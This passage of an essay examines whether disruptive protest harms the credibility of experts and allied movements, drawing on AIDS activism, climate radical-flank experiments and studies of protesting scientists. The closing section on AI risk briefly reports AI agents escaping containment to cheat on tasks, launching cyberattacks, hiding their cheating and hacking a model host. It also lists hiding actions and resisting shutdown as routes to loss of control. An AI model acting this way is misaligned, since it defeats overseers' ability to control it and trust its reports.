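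The results for AZT combined with ddC came two months later. The FDA had approved the combination in 1992 largely because it raised T-cell counts. In the trial, 39% of patients on both drugs became seriously ill or died, compared with 42% on AZT alone and 43% on ddC alone. The difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance. When the lead researcher emphasised a subgroup that had done better, TAG members objected that this broke the rules of a randomised trial. "You have staked your career on these drugs. I have staked my life," Barr shouted.

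By 1994 TAG was warning that accelerated approval might encourage companies to produce more mediocre drugs and neglect the studies they had promised. It called for trials with thousands of patients that measured sickness and death, but not for an end to the policy. Project Inform defended quick approval because people who were dying could not wait. Some evidence went against TAG, as later data suggested that ddI's effect on T cells had predicted a real benefit. In early 1996 the FDA approved a much better drug, ritonavir, after a trial of 1,090 patients in which 4.8% of those taking it died, compared with 8.4% on a placebo. Both groups could also take AZT or a similar drug, a freedom that activists had demanded for years.

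### What else could explain the concessions

ACT UP had conservative allies at the Heritage Foundation, the *Wall Street Journal* and the White House, who had long wanted the FDA to approve drugs faster for reasons unrelated to the protests. Their influence could explain much of the FDA's concessions, which had begun before the October 1988 protest. But the push for deregulation doesn't explain why researchers broadened the entry rules for their trials or gave patients committee seats, since neither change made a drug easier to sell.

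Statisticians better explain the change in entry rules. Ellenberg said the activists wanted "pretty much" what the statisticians wanted, and cancer researchers already used some of these methods. The activists contributed by making AIDS researchers listen to advice they had been ignoring.

Fauci also mattered a great deal. According to one account that Epstein cites, he told Hoth in 1989, before the NIH protest, to get researchers used to the idea of activists on their committees. Many researchers resisted, and one asked what would happen to serious discussion if an activist came with a pet drug to promote. Fauci may have wanted to admit the activists anyway and found it easier to overrule his colleagues with a thousand protesters outside. But he was receptive partly because of the activists' arguments. He had turned down Callen in 1987, and he said that he came to see much of the activists'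 criticism as "absolutely valid".

The hardest rival explanation to dismiss is that patients had standing because they were dying and researchers could not run trials without them. Engineers do not depend on protesters outside a reactor in this way. But although being a patient gave activists a claim to be heard about trials, it did not make experts believe whatever they said. Callen had the same standing and helped to win approval for pentamidine, yet he failed to persuade most scientists that HIV was not the cause of AIDS.

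These events suggest a limit to the credibility hypothesis: disruption does less harm when the same movement can argue the science. Officials who had watched a die-in could meet its organisers and judge how well they knew the science, much as engineers could judge the Union of Concerned Scientists by the accuracy of its reports. Like the dam regulators, these officials could check the arguments themselves. Most of the public could not check them, and Epstein did not measure whether the protests changed the public's trust in AIDS researchers or activists. He also warns that officials had reason to flatter activists whose cooperation they needed, so their praise may overstate how far they forgave the protests.

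## Climate disruption and support for moderate groups

The climate movement is the main example of a movement that appeals to expert consensus. If the credibility hypothesis is right, disruption should harm it more than almost any other movement.

The climate movement also has an active radical flank. Since 2018, Extinction Rebellion, Just Stop Oil in Britain and Last Generation in Germany have blocked roads, glued themselves to the pavement and, in one case, thrown soup at a Van Gogh painting. Moderates such as Friends of the Earth and the school strikers of Fridays for Future mostly campaign lawfully. Researchers have repeatedly studied how the disruption affects support for the moderates, but much less often how it affects trust in climate scientists.

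### Contrast in controlled experiments

The best evidence for a contrast effect comes from two online experiments by Simpson and colleagues with 2,772 Americans. Each person read about two groups in the same movement. The researchers randomly varied the first group's tactics and demands, which produced four versions of its description. Everyone read the same description of the second group, which was moderate.

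The animal rights experiment had 1,116 participants. The first activist group wanted either kinder treatment of animals on factory farms or a complete end to eating and using animals. Its members either marched and held teach-ins, or they blocked traffic and poured blood and entrails over streets and meat trucks, with some advocating violence against farmers.

The climate experiment had 1,656 participants. The first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its members either marched and held teach-ins, or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The moderate group, called Global Warming Warning, taught people about the scientific consensus, lobbied governments and demonstrated peacefully.

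The table shows how people rated the moderate group when the other group was peaceful and when it used radical tactics. The figure in brackets is the change, measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary.

| Rating of the moderate group | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 5.01 → 5.25 (+0.14) | 69.3 → 73.2 (+0.14) |
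| Identification with the group | 4.09 → 4.44 (+0.19) | 53.8 → 59.0 (+0.17) |
| How radical its tactics seemed | 2.28 → 2.15 (−0.12) | 19.1 → 14.9 (−0.21) |
| Willingness to act on its behalf | not measured | 48.9 → 53.1 (+0.13) |

A gain of 0.14 standard deviations is small. A randomly chosen person who had read about radical tactics would support the moderates more strongly than a randomly chosen person from the other condition only about 54% of the time. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics also reduced support for the group using them by 0.95 points, about four times the moderates' gain. Radical demands made the group making them less popular but did not change support for the moderates. Democrats, Republicans and independents reacted in much the same way.

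Simpson and colleagues think the moderates' tactics looked milder beside the stone-throwing, so people felt closer to them and supported them more. They measured these feelings but did not manipulate them, so people may instead have felt closer to a group because they already supported it. In the climate data, radical tactics also went with slightly lower support for the moderates once the researchers adjusted for participants' estimates of the moderates' popularity. Some guilt by association may therefore have occurred, but the contrast with the radicals outweighed it.

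Dasch and colleagues ran two similar experiments and got different results. In the first, 485 people in Britain read about two groups protesting against a university's cuts to sustainable catering. In one version, the second group harassed people who ignored its petition, and a security guard was hurt at its demonstration. Support for the peaceful group was 4.12 on a seven-point scale in that version and 3.36 when both groups were peaceful, a gain of 0.50 standard deviations.

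In the second experiment, 455 Americans read about a campaign against fracking. Support for the peaceful group was only 0.16 standard deviations higher when the other group was violent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who cared more about the environment supported the peaceful group more, but the difference between them and other participants was not statistically clear. The clearest effect was on support for the radical group, which rioted and vandalised the mayor's house. Its support was 2.70 when the other group was also violent and 1.91 when the other group was peaceful. People seem to have judged the same acts more harshly when they could see a peaceful alternative.

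The American article mentioned that the two groups had once been one group but split over tactics, while the British article gave them no shared history. Dasch and colleagues suggest that this might explain the different results. If so, moderates who have visibly broken away from radicals may gain less than those who were never connected to them, perhaps because the public still associates the two.

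Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the catering experiment with 127 Americans and found a gain for the moderates of only 0.03 standard deviations. With so few people, the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.3 and +0.4. The result makes a gain as large as the original unlikely, at least among Americans, but is compatible with the 0.14 that Simpson and colleagues found. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.14 takes about 1,600 people.

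### Polling around a motorway blockade

From 7 to 11 November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists stopped traffic on the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing the gantries above it. Social Change Lab, a group that researches protest movements, knew the dates in advance and commissioned the polling firm YouGov to survey 1,741 people on 4 November and 1,415 of them again between 14 and 21 November.

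The share of people who supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil grew more also tended to show larger increases in identification with Friends of the Earth (p=0.004) and support for it (p=0.007). If there were no link, chance would produce one at least this strong only about four times in 1,000 for identification and seven times in 1,000 for support.

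The link between awareness and support was clear but weak. Each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.09 points more support. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, so the link accounts for only about 0.02 points of the 0.06-point rise in support, or about a third.

Unlike the experiments, the poll covered a real campaign that people had heard about in the usual ways, but it is weaker evidence that the blockades caused the change. In an experiment, researchers randomly choose who reads about the radicals. The groups should otherwise be alike, so a difference too large to be chance must come from what they read. The poll had no comparison group of people who had missed the blockades, so other news that fortnight could have moved opinion. Social Change Lab thinks the UN climate summit COP27, which ran from 6 to 18 November, was the main reason support for climate policies rose between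 the two surveys.

Social Change Lab argues that the summit does not explain the link between awareness of Just Stop Oil and support for Friends of the Earth. If climate news had simply made people greener, those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil should also have become more supportive of climate policies, and they did not. This is a reasonable point, but people choose how much news to follow. Someone who read more about the climate that week would have come across both organisations, whether or not the blockades made Friends of the Earth look sensible. The survey also asked about the two groups together, which may have created some of the contrast.

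### When moderates gain nothing or lose support

The largest experiment found no contrast effect. Fuller and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, surveyed a representative sample of 8,001 French people. Participants either read about one of four protests (a peaceful march, an office occupation, blocked public transport or damaged infrastructure) or were in a control group. The extreme protests reduced support for the activists and willingness to join the climate movement, and did not increase support for a more moderate climate group. If the researchers divided participants evenly, each condition had about 1,600 people, and the researchers should usually have detected a gain of 0.14 standard deviations.

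The radicals in the experiments that found contrast were often violent towards people. Those in the French experiment were not, so the moderates may have looked less mild by comparison. This can't be the whole explanation, because the M25 activists were also nonviolent.

A German experiment also found no gain in support for moderate groups, though it found no loss either. Joly and colleagues had 1,698 people read about a climate protest near the Transport Ministry in Berlin, either in a park or in the middle of the street. Approval of the action fell from 8.0 to 5.9 on an 11-point scale when the protesters blocked the street, but feelings about Fridays for Future and voting intentions hardly changed. The participants were volunteers and leaned left. Of those who read about the park protest, 23% later said the activists had blocked a street. By June 2023 Germans had heard so much about road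 blockades that one more article may not have affected them much.

Anthropocene describes two studies by Nylund and colleagues, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, which likewise found no evidence that blockades and spray paint reduced support for the wider movement.

How moderates respond to the radicals may also matter. *They're going too far*, an Austrian experiment with 1,407 people, found that radicals increased support for a moderate group only if the group distanced itself from them. A group that endorsed the radicals' actions gained no support. The moderates in Simpson and colleagues' experiments gained support without saying anything about the radicals, so public condemnation may not always be necessary.

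Some average results near zero may conceal opposite reactions on the left and the right. In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments about Fridays for Future and Last Generation. They used a language model, checked against human raters, to score how favourable each text was to Fridays for Future. They compared what happened after a month of heavy coverage of Last Generation with what happened after heavy coverage of Fridays for Future.

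The comments came from two newspapers. The table shows how the odds of a more favourable comment about Fridays for Future changed with every ten extra articles in the previous 30 days.

| Newspaper | Ten more articles on Last Generation | Ten more articles on Fridays for Future |
|---|---|---|
| *Die Zeit* (left-leaning) | 7% higher | 10% lower |
| *Die Welt* (right-leaning) | 5% lower | 4% higher |

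Radical protest therefore coincided with a short-lived gain for the moderates among left-leaning commenters and a loss among right-leaning ones. Over several years, comments in *Die Zeit* became more favourable as coverage of either group accumulated, but only half as quickly with coverage of Last Generation. People who comment on news articles are an unusual group, and Mayrhofer and colleagues could not control what else was happening in German politics. But the M25 polling gave a similar result. Among people who identified little with Friends of the Earth, those who knew more about Just Stop Oil tended to be less supportive of climate policies.

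Some evidence also suggests that moderates can lose votes. Dasch and colleagues cite Farrer and Klein, who found that the US Green Party did worse in elections where environmental sabotage had occurred nearby. The experiments may miss such reactions because reading about an invented group is very different from living near actual sabotage.

### From support for groups to trust in scientists

The published results of these studies cover support for groups, policies and causes, but not trust in climate scientists. The nearest measures were these:

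| Study | Nearest measure to trust in climate science | Effect of radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, climate experiment | Support for climate policies | No fall |
| Social Change Lab | Support for climate policies | No clear link with awareness of Just Stop Oil |
| Dasch and colleagues, American experiment | Agreement with statements such as that over-consumption seriously threatens life on Earth | No clear difference |
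| Joly and colleagues | Support for the protesters' demands | No clear difference |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | Support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies | Fell, and fell further with more extreme tactics |

An Italian experiment measured belief in a scientific claim as well as support for environmental groups. In *Mona Lisa is not smiling anymore*, Mannoni (2026) surveyed 1,004 people in August and September 2024. One group read a real news report about climate activists who had targeted the *Mona Lisa* that January, and the other read nothing. Those who read the report were not clearly more likely to deny that climate change depends on human action, or to say that people exaggerate environmental threats. They were also about as willing as the other group to give a one-euro bonus to Greenpeace, WWF or the Italian group Legambiente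 instead of keeping it.

Italy had seen more protests of this kind than any other country, so the report mostly reminded people of something they already had an opinion about. Any damage that earlier protests had done to belief in climate science would have been present in both groups, so Mannoni could not have detected it. With about 500 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a change of five percentage points. In the hypothetical blockade example, a fall in trust of just under eight points was enough to cancel the benefit of a slightly larger audience. The Italian result is good evidence against a large loss of belief, but a smaller loss could still matter.

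Non-experimental evidence is also fairly reassuring. Social Change Lab had polled people about an earlier Just Stop Oil campaign, against oil depots in April 2022, and found no harm to support for climate policies. *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience in Germany* (Brehm and Gruhl, 2024) found that concern about climate change rose after protests, with no clear sign that confrontational ones reduced it. Concern would be unlikely to rise if the public were losing faith in climate scientists, though experiences such as seeing a flood can also increase it.

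These results weaken the credibility hypothesis's spillover claim, at least for moderate groups. People disliked the radicals in nearly every experiment, yet support for the moderates usually rose a little or stayed the same. Fridays for Future is a protest movement that also demands faster climate action. If anger at road blockades seldom turns people against even that movement, it seems less likely to turn them against a climatologist who has never joined a protest.

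Scientists, however, are persuasive partly because they seem not to take sides, whereas people expect a campaign group to do so. Slight suspicion about motives might therefore hurt scientists more than Friends of the Earth. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* describes an experiment that measured trust in environmental science, but the protesters in it included scientists. The M25 survey could have covered lay protest with two more questions, on how competent and how honest people think climate scientists are, although COP27 would have complicated the answers.

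The fall in support for climate policies in France is the most worrying result for climate campaigners, but it does not show that the policies lost support because they rely on expert authority. Someone can accept everything climate scientists say and still turn against a carbon tax because the people demanding it are irritating. In *The activist's dilemma*, extreme protest also reduced support for causes that hardly depend on experts, such as opposition to Donald Trump. Disruption may therefore hurt climate policy the same way it hurts other causes, without making anyone doubt the science.

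## Scientists who protest and what it does to their credibility

People angered by a road blockade may seldom hold it against climatologists who took no part, but some climatologists now join blockades. These scientists are both experts and radicals, so anyone who dislikes the protest has a direct reason to think less of them as experts. If radical tactics reduce experts' credibility anywhere, they should do so when the experts themselves take part.

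Scientists for Extinction Rebellion, founded in 2019, is a British network of about 400 natural and social scientists. Scientist Rebellion, whose founders spilled paint in a protest against the Royal Society in 2020, is active in more than 30 countries. Wyatt, Gardner and Thierry (2024), who belong to these groups, describe the groups' protests in *Actions speak louder than words*. Members have blocked private jets and a coal train, and in Spain scientists threw buckets of fake blood on the steps of parliament. In one survey the paper cites, 23% of scientists had joined legal climate protests and 10% had engaged in civil disobedience. Scientists who care about the climate were probably more likely to answer, so the true shares may be lower.

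### Joining a protest compared with endorsing one

*Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) reports the largest experiment on scientists who protest. It is a registered report, so the journal reviewed the hypotheses and methods before the researchers collected data.

In October 2024, 2,856 Americans, representative of the population by age and sex, read a short news article about a protest against offshore oil drilling. The protest was either a legal march or an act of civil disobedience that ended in arrests. An environmental scientist called Dr Alex Fraser endorsed the protest, joined it or did not appear in the article. In the versions without Fraser, all the protesters were ordinary citizens. Roughly 475 people read each of the six versions.

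Participants then rated how much they trusted Fraser, and environmental scientists in general, as sources of information about climate change. They also gave their views on the activists and offshore drilling, and chose how much of a possible $100 bonus to donate to an environmental organisation.

The researchers reported Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For trust in environmental scientists in general, the factor was 38, meaning that the data were 38 times as probable if Fraser's involvement made no difference as they would be if it made one. This is very strong evidence of no effect. For trust in Fraser himself, the factor was only 1.85, which hardly favours either hypothesis. If anything, people trusted him more when he joined the protest than when he only endorsed it.

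Fraser's support didn't help the protesters either. Dablander and colleagues had predicted that a scientist's support would turn people against drilling and make the protest look less radical. But the results on drilling were 44 times as probable if the support had no effect as if it had the predicted effect, and people tended to find the protest most radical when Fraser endorsed it without taking part. Civil disobedience made the activists much less popular than a march did and slightly reduced donations, but it did not seem to change opinions on drilling.

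Many readers may have overlooked Fraser. Only 29% of those whose article included him mentioned a scientist joining or endorsing the protest when asked how the article portrayed it. Every version also included a paragraph on what scientists say about limiting warming, so even readers of the versions without Fraser could see that the protesters had scientific support.

### Civil disobedience compared with teaching

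*Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) found that protest reduces scientists' credibility. Each participant read about an activist scientist and a non-activist scientist and rated both.

In the first study, 491 Americans compared a scientist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians with one who gave interviews as "a neutral expert". They rated the activist slightly less competent (5.44 against 5.65 on a seven-point scale, or 0.15 standard deviations) and slightly more hypocritical (0.10 standard deviations). They rated the two about equally moral and friendly, and agreed with both to about the same extent.

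The second study, in September 2025, had 636 participants and a sharper contrast between two scientists. One organised street protests and had recently been arrested with a group that tried to block trains carrying fracked gas or plastic goods into a port. The other taught, ran a lecture series and answered people's questions about climate change.

| Rating | Teacher | Arrested activist | Difference in standard deviations |
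|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise (1–7) | 6.24 | 5.42 | −0.63 |
| Integrity (1–7) | 5.98 | 5.33 | −0.47 |
| Goodwill towards others (1–7) | 6.07 | 5.07 | −0.67 |
| Hypocrisy (1–7) | 1.75 | 2.49 | +0.52 |
| Concern for the environment (1–7) | 6.19 | 5.96 | −0.19 |
| Credibility of the findings (0–10) | 8.15 | 6.71 | −0.54 |
| Participant's own intention to act (0–10) | 6.99 | 6.31 | −0.23 |
| Trust in scientists in the same field (1–7) | 5.52 | 5.13 | −0.25 |

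People still thought fairly well of the scientist who was arrested, but the arrest made them trust that scientist's colleagues a little less, the kind of spillover the credibility hypothesis predicts. Trust in the field fell from 5.32 to 4.76 among participants who did not consider themselves activists and hardly changed among those who did. The loss of trust was also larger among people on the right and people who trusted science less to begin with, the groups that a movement invoking expert consensus most needs to persuade.

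The arrest made the scientist seem more hypocritical and less concerned about the environment, which is odd because people who accept arrest for a cause usually mean what they say. Participants may have formed a worse overall impression of the scientist and rated every trait less favorably. If so, the lower expertise rating doesn't show that they found reason to doubt the science.

A protesting scientist may also reach more people. If people accepted findings in proportion to the credibility ratings, the activist would need an audience about 21% larger than the teacher's to convince as many (8.15 ÷ 6.71 ≈ 1.21). An arrest could easily bring that much attention, since few lecture series make the news. But people would also trust the activist's colleagues somewhat less, and those colleagues wouldn't necessarily gain a larger audience.

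### Why the two experiments disagree

The studies disagree partly because they used different comparison groups. Dablander and colleagues compared a scientist, Fraser, who joined a protest with one who endorsed it, and they could not ask about trust in Fraser in the condition where he did not appear. Someone who endorses a protest has already taken a side. If taking a side causes most of the loss of credibility, joining the protest as well reduces credibility only a little further. Thürmer and colleagues compared their activist with a scientist who had taken no side, so they could detect the full loss.

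This explanation doesn't work for trust in other scientists. Dablander and colleagues asked everyone about environmental scientists in general, including people who had read about no protesting scientist, and still found no effect. Other differences between the experiments probably matter here:

- Thürmer's participants rated an activist and a teacher one after the other, which encourages people to compare them and makes small differences easier to detect.
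- They read a description that was entirely about the scientist, while Fraser was one detail in a news story.
- They rated scientists in the activist's own narrow field, such as the effect of energy use on emissions, who may seem more closely connected to the activist than environmental scientists in general.

The descriptions in the second study also differed in ways other than the protest. The teacher offered "evidence-based information", while the activist urged "drastic action" and spent all their time outside the lab on activism. Participants may have favored the teacher partly for teaching, and not only because the activist was arrested. A fairer test would describe two scientists who both teach and answer questions, only one of whom has broken the law.

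In an earlier experiment by Friedman (2024), however, American students who read about a scientist studying falling wind speeds found the scientist no less credible after civil disobedience, and they saw a greater risk to humanity. Thürmer and colleagues argue in their discussion that Friedman had no comparison scientist who stayed out of activism. But their introduction mentions one who was "just teaching", and Dablander and colleagues also describe teaching as one of Friedman's comparisons. If so, a missing comparison can't explain why the students didn't lose trust. The students leaned left, which might explain it, since people on the left also reacted least to the arrest in the 2026 study.

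### Milder forms of advocacy

Most experiments on outspoken scientists have tested statements rather than protests. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists*, a publisher's summary, describes one that John Kotcher and colleagues published in 2017. E Magazine's *Why Scientists Should Speak Out* reports that more than 1,200 participants each read one of six Facebook posts by an invented scientist, Dr Dave Wilson. In these posts Wilson did one of the following:

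- reported a recent finding
- described the risks and effects of climate change
- discussed the pros and cons of different policies
- called for action in general terms
- called for limits on carbon dioxide from coal-burning power plants
- called for more nuclear power plants

Only the call for nuclear plants reduced his credibility, and Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy study suggests* describes the loss as slight. The other five posts did no harm, although the first was hardly advocacy. Wilson asked for a specific policy in each of the last two posts, so people seem to have objected to nuclear power rather than to a scientist recommending a policy. A scientist who joins a radical group may also lose credibility over the group's demands, because the public will connect the scientist with those as well as with its tactics.

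Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) tested even gentler advocacy in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*. They asked 996 Dutch adults to read an article about replacing garden tiles with plants, supposedly by a professor of ecology and climate. In one version the professor gave only facts, while in the other he told readers to get rid of their tiles and mentioned that he had removed his own.

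Readers found the professor slightly more credible when he gave advice, by roughly 0.2 points at most on a seven-point scale. He seemed more sensitive, but not more expert or trustworthy. The advice did not make readers more likely overall to feel that they should do something about their own gardens. It also divided them a little, tending to lower the professor's credibility among those who worried less about climate change and raise it among those who worried more. Few people object to advice about plants, so this is close to a best case for advocacy.

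These studies and the two by Thürmer and colleagues suggest a rough pattern. Scientists seem to gain goodwill when they give friendly advice, keep about the same amount when they attend rallies, and lose some when they are arrested. The studies differed in topic, country and the questions they asked, so only an experiment that tested all three actions on the same audience could confirm the pattern.

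### The March for Science

In late April 2017, scientists and their supporters held March for Science rallies across the United States. The march's core principles included a call for "evidence-based policies". Just before the march, an article on the political science site Good Authority warned that such appeals could backfire in a polarised country. Scientific evidence can't settle what a government should do, because people also disagree about risk, liberty and justice.

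In *The Polarizing Effect of the March for Science on Attitudes toward Scientists*, Motta (2018) surveyed the same people online three days before the march and two days after it. He reports that liberals' attitudes to scientists became more positive and conservatives' more negative. Attitudes to scientific research hardly changed in either group, so conservatives' lower opinion of scientists did not extend to scientific research, at least for the first few days.

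Like the M25 polling, Motta's survey had no comparison group, so other news that week might have moved opinion. As with the German reader comments about Fridays for Future, an average could also hide differences between groups, in this case liberals and conservatives. A movement that most liberals already support loses more than it gains if it wins liberals' trust but loses conservatives' trust.

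Dablander and colleagues looked for a similar split between Democrats and Republicans and found none. Their participants read one article about one scientist, whereas the march involved scientists all over the country and may have made the whole profession look political.

Only 7% of Americans expected the marches to do harm, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans Divided on Whether Recent Science Protests Will Benefit Scientists' Causes* (2017), while 44% expected them to increase public support for science and 44% expected no difference. Democrats and younger adults were more likely to expect an increase. Motta's results suggest that the 7% were partly right, since the march seems to have hurt scientists' reputation among conservatives.

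### How protesting scientists protect their reputation

The social psychologist Finnerty (2026) spent two years with Scientists for Extinction Rebellion as both a member and a researcher. *Scientists as activists* describes how carefully the group's members try to look and behave like scientists while breaking the law.

On 13 April 2022 a group of scientists protested at the British government department responsible for energy policy. They had wanted a slogan that was both striking and defensible, and settled on "New Oil and Gas = Death". Some members admired Scientist Rebellion's use of paint, but one thought it might not fit the image of a scientist. Instead, members in lab coats pasted research papers to the windows, and some glued their hands to the glass. Police arrested nine people. The protest got more press coverage than a larger blockade that Extinction Rebellion was holding at Shell's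 headquarters, which supports the argument that scientists attract more attention than other protesters.

Scientists adopted the lab coat as a protest uniform after the March for Science. At first it seemed to protect the people who wore it. In October 2019 police carried scientists out of the road without arresting them, but two years later police at the UN climate summit in Glasgow made the first mass arrest of scientists. The coat also put off some sociologists and anthropologists, who don't work in laboratories and looked for a symbol of their own.

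People often expected anyone in a lab coat to know about every kind of science. At a march in 2023, Finnerty carried a placard about the loss of old forests, and a man filming the event asked him to explain the subject. Finnerty replied that colleagues had prepared the figure. The group had its members check the placards together, told people each member's specialism, and passed on questions that someone else could answer better. It also required members to have at least a master's degree in a natural or social science. Passers-by and journalists still asked whether the protesters were "real" scientists, and the *Daily Mail* called them "activists in lab coats".

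These rules resemble Henry Kendall's at the Union of Concerned Scientists, which tried never to go beyond the evidence. They protect a group from looking ignorant. But the people who gave the arrested scientist lower ratings in Thürmer's experiment had not caught the scientist in an error, so accuracy alone may not prevent the loss of credibility. The lab coat could even increase the damage to other scientists, because it presents the protest as something scientists do. Thürmer and colleagues suggest the opposite approach, in which scientists protest as private citizens and keep their profession out of it, but they would then lose much of the attention that the coats attract. Finnerty did not measure how the public reacted, so neither approach has been properly tested.

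### The debate over civil disobedience by scientists

Capstick, Thierry and colleagues made the best-known case for civil disobedience by scientists in *Civil disobedience by scientists helps press for urgent climate action* (2022). All of them have taken part in groups that use civil disobedience. They begin by arguing that it works. The British parliament supported a declaration of a climate emergency after Extinction Rebellion's protests in 2019, and a review of campaigns against fossil fuel projects around the world found that civil disobedience improved their chances of success.

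They also argue that it is hard to believe someone who warns of a catastrophe and then carries on as usual, and that risking arrest clearly shows a scientist is sincere. In its manifesto, Scientist Rebellion similarly argues that the public won't treat climate change as an emergency unless the people who understand it best do so.

Capstick and colleagues accept that breaking the law needs special justification. The cause must involve an unjust threat to people's lives or well-being, the action must be likely to help without doing harm, and other methods must have failed. They think decades of ignored warnings show that other methods have failed. Scientists should also accept the risk of arrest, which shows that they reject a particular policy and not the authority of the law in general.

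Many scientists disagree. Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025) interviewed 47 climate scientists for *Advocacy – defending science or destroying it?* Some feared that advocacy would compromise their impartiality and expose them to accusations of bias or abuse of authority. Others saw warning the public as part of their job and a way of defending science. Capstick and colleagues reply to the first group that science has never been free of values, and that politely handing evidence to people in power suits those who want nothing to change, so it is not neutral.

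That reply answers the worry about impartiality better than the worry about authority. As with fluoridation, expertise on the facts doesn't settle the policy, and scientists in lab coats who demand an end to drilling may seem to claim authority over both. They could avoid this by saying which part of their demand is a finding and which is opinion, though that is hard to fit in a slogan.

There was less evidence on credibility than either side suggested. Capstick and colleagues cited Kotcher's experiment, among others, to argue that fears about losing credibility might be misplaced. But as Eos pointed out, Kotcher had not tested rallies or civil disobedience. Later experiments gave mixed support to Capstick and colleagues' argument about sincerity. The students in Friedman's experiment saw a greater danger when a scientist broke the law, but Thürmer's participants became less willing to act,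 and Dablander's were no more opposed to drilling.

Survey results on what the public wants from scientists depend heavily on the question. Van Sebille and colleagues cite a study in which 74% of Americans and 70% of Germans thought climate scientists should actively advocate specific policies. Thürmer and colleagues cite another in which only 51% of Americans (67% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans) wanted scientists to take an active part in policy debates. Neither question mentioned breaking the law.

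Scientists may also fear their colleagues and employers more than the public. In 2022 Peter Kalmus and Rose Abramoff briefly held up a banner reading "Out of the lab & into the streets" at a conference of the American Geophysical Union. The union punished them but reversed its decision after thousands of scientists wrote in their support. Scientists who disapproved had less reason to write, so this support may not reflect what most scientists thought. The next year the union's conference included a session on activism by scientists, which Kalmus and Abramoff helped to organise. If the punishment had stood, other experts might have kept quiet.

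### When only the experts' allies protest

The credibility hypothesis mainly concerns a different case, in which experts stay out of the protest and other people block the road. In Thürmer's second study, trust in a field fell by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale when one of its own scientists broke the law. A stranger's arrest gives people less reason to doubt those scientists, so it should usually reduce trust in them by less. But the study used one description of one scientist, so it can't show what happens when people read about blockades for years, or when politicians keep telling them that the experts and the protesters are the same people.

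Dablander's experiment provides a partial test, though the researchers did not design it as one. In the versions without Fraser, ordinary citizens either marched legally or broke the law, and the article mentioned the science behind their demands. Participants then rated their trust in environmental scientists. Across all versions, the data were about 4.5 times as probable if the type of protest did not affect that trust as if it did. There was also strong evidence that this did not depend on Fraser's involvement.

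Of these experiments, this one came closest to measuring spillover from lay radicals to experts, and it found none. But every article described a protest, so the experiment could not have detected a loss of trust that marches and blockades cause equally. It also measured trust with a single question, which can't separate doubts about scientists' competence from doubts about their motives. And environmental scientists largely agree that climate change is dangerous, so the result may not apply where experts are more divided, as they are about AI.

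Another version of the article could test whether experts benefit from distancing themselves from radicals. In it, Fraser would share the protesters' concern about drilling but publicly criticise the blockade. Moderate groups in the Austrian experiment gained support when they distanced themselves from radicals, but nobody has shown that the same is true of scientists.

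## What the case about AI risk rests on

Experts disagree about AI much more than climate scientists disagree about warming, and many AI experts work for the companies that critics want to restrain. How well the credibility hypothesis fits AI risk depends on both facts and, more basically, on how much of the argument people have to accept on experts' authority.

### What people can judge for themselves

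Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, gives a short version of the argument. Joe Benton left Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, in August 2026. In outline, he makes four claims:

1. AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human.
2. Such systems may have aims that differ from those of the people in charge of them.
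3. People may be unable to restrain them, and humanity might not survive.
4. Competition pushes every company to spend too little on safety.

A lay person can follow most of the case about AI risk without training. The companies announce what they are trying to build, and competition makes firms cut corners in many other industries. Something more capable than people could also be dangerous if its goals conflicted with theirs. Anyone can decide on these grounds that such a system shouldn't be built, but it takes a specialist to tell whether safeguards would control it.

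The hardest claim for a lay person to judge is that an AI would have goals of its own. A calculator is far better than people at arithmetic but has no goals. The technical questions include whether training leads capable systems to pursue goals, whether those goals would conflict with human ones, how likely a disaster is, how soon it could come and whether a given safeguard works.

In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), Bengio, a computer scientist whose research helped to create modern AI, said that companies' AI agents had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, launched cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. Benton mentions hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A newspaper reader can see that these systems misbehaved, but can't tell whether a more capable system that behaved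 this way would be a nuisance or a catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would need to be much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting attempts to shut them down.

Someone who would refuse even a 1% chance of extinction doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 5% or 20%, but does need to know that it isn't negligible. Estimates of that chance can depend heavily on how the question is asked. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* describes a 2023 survey in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When the question instead asked for odds of one in some number, and gave the odds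 of other events as examples, the estimate fell to about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. If estimates of the danger from AI are anywhere near as sensitive to wording, the public learns very little from a single number.

### How AI researchers divide

The most quoted estimate of the risk comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them answered a question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises this way of asking the question and reports critics' view that preoccupation with speculative scenarios distracts society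 from present harms such as discrimination.

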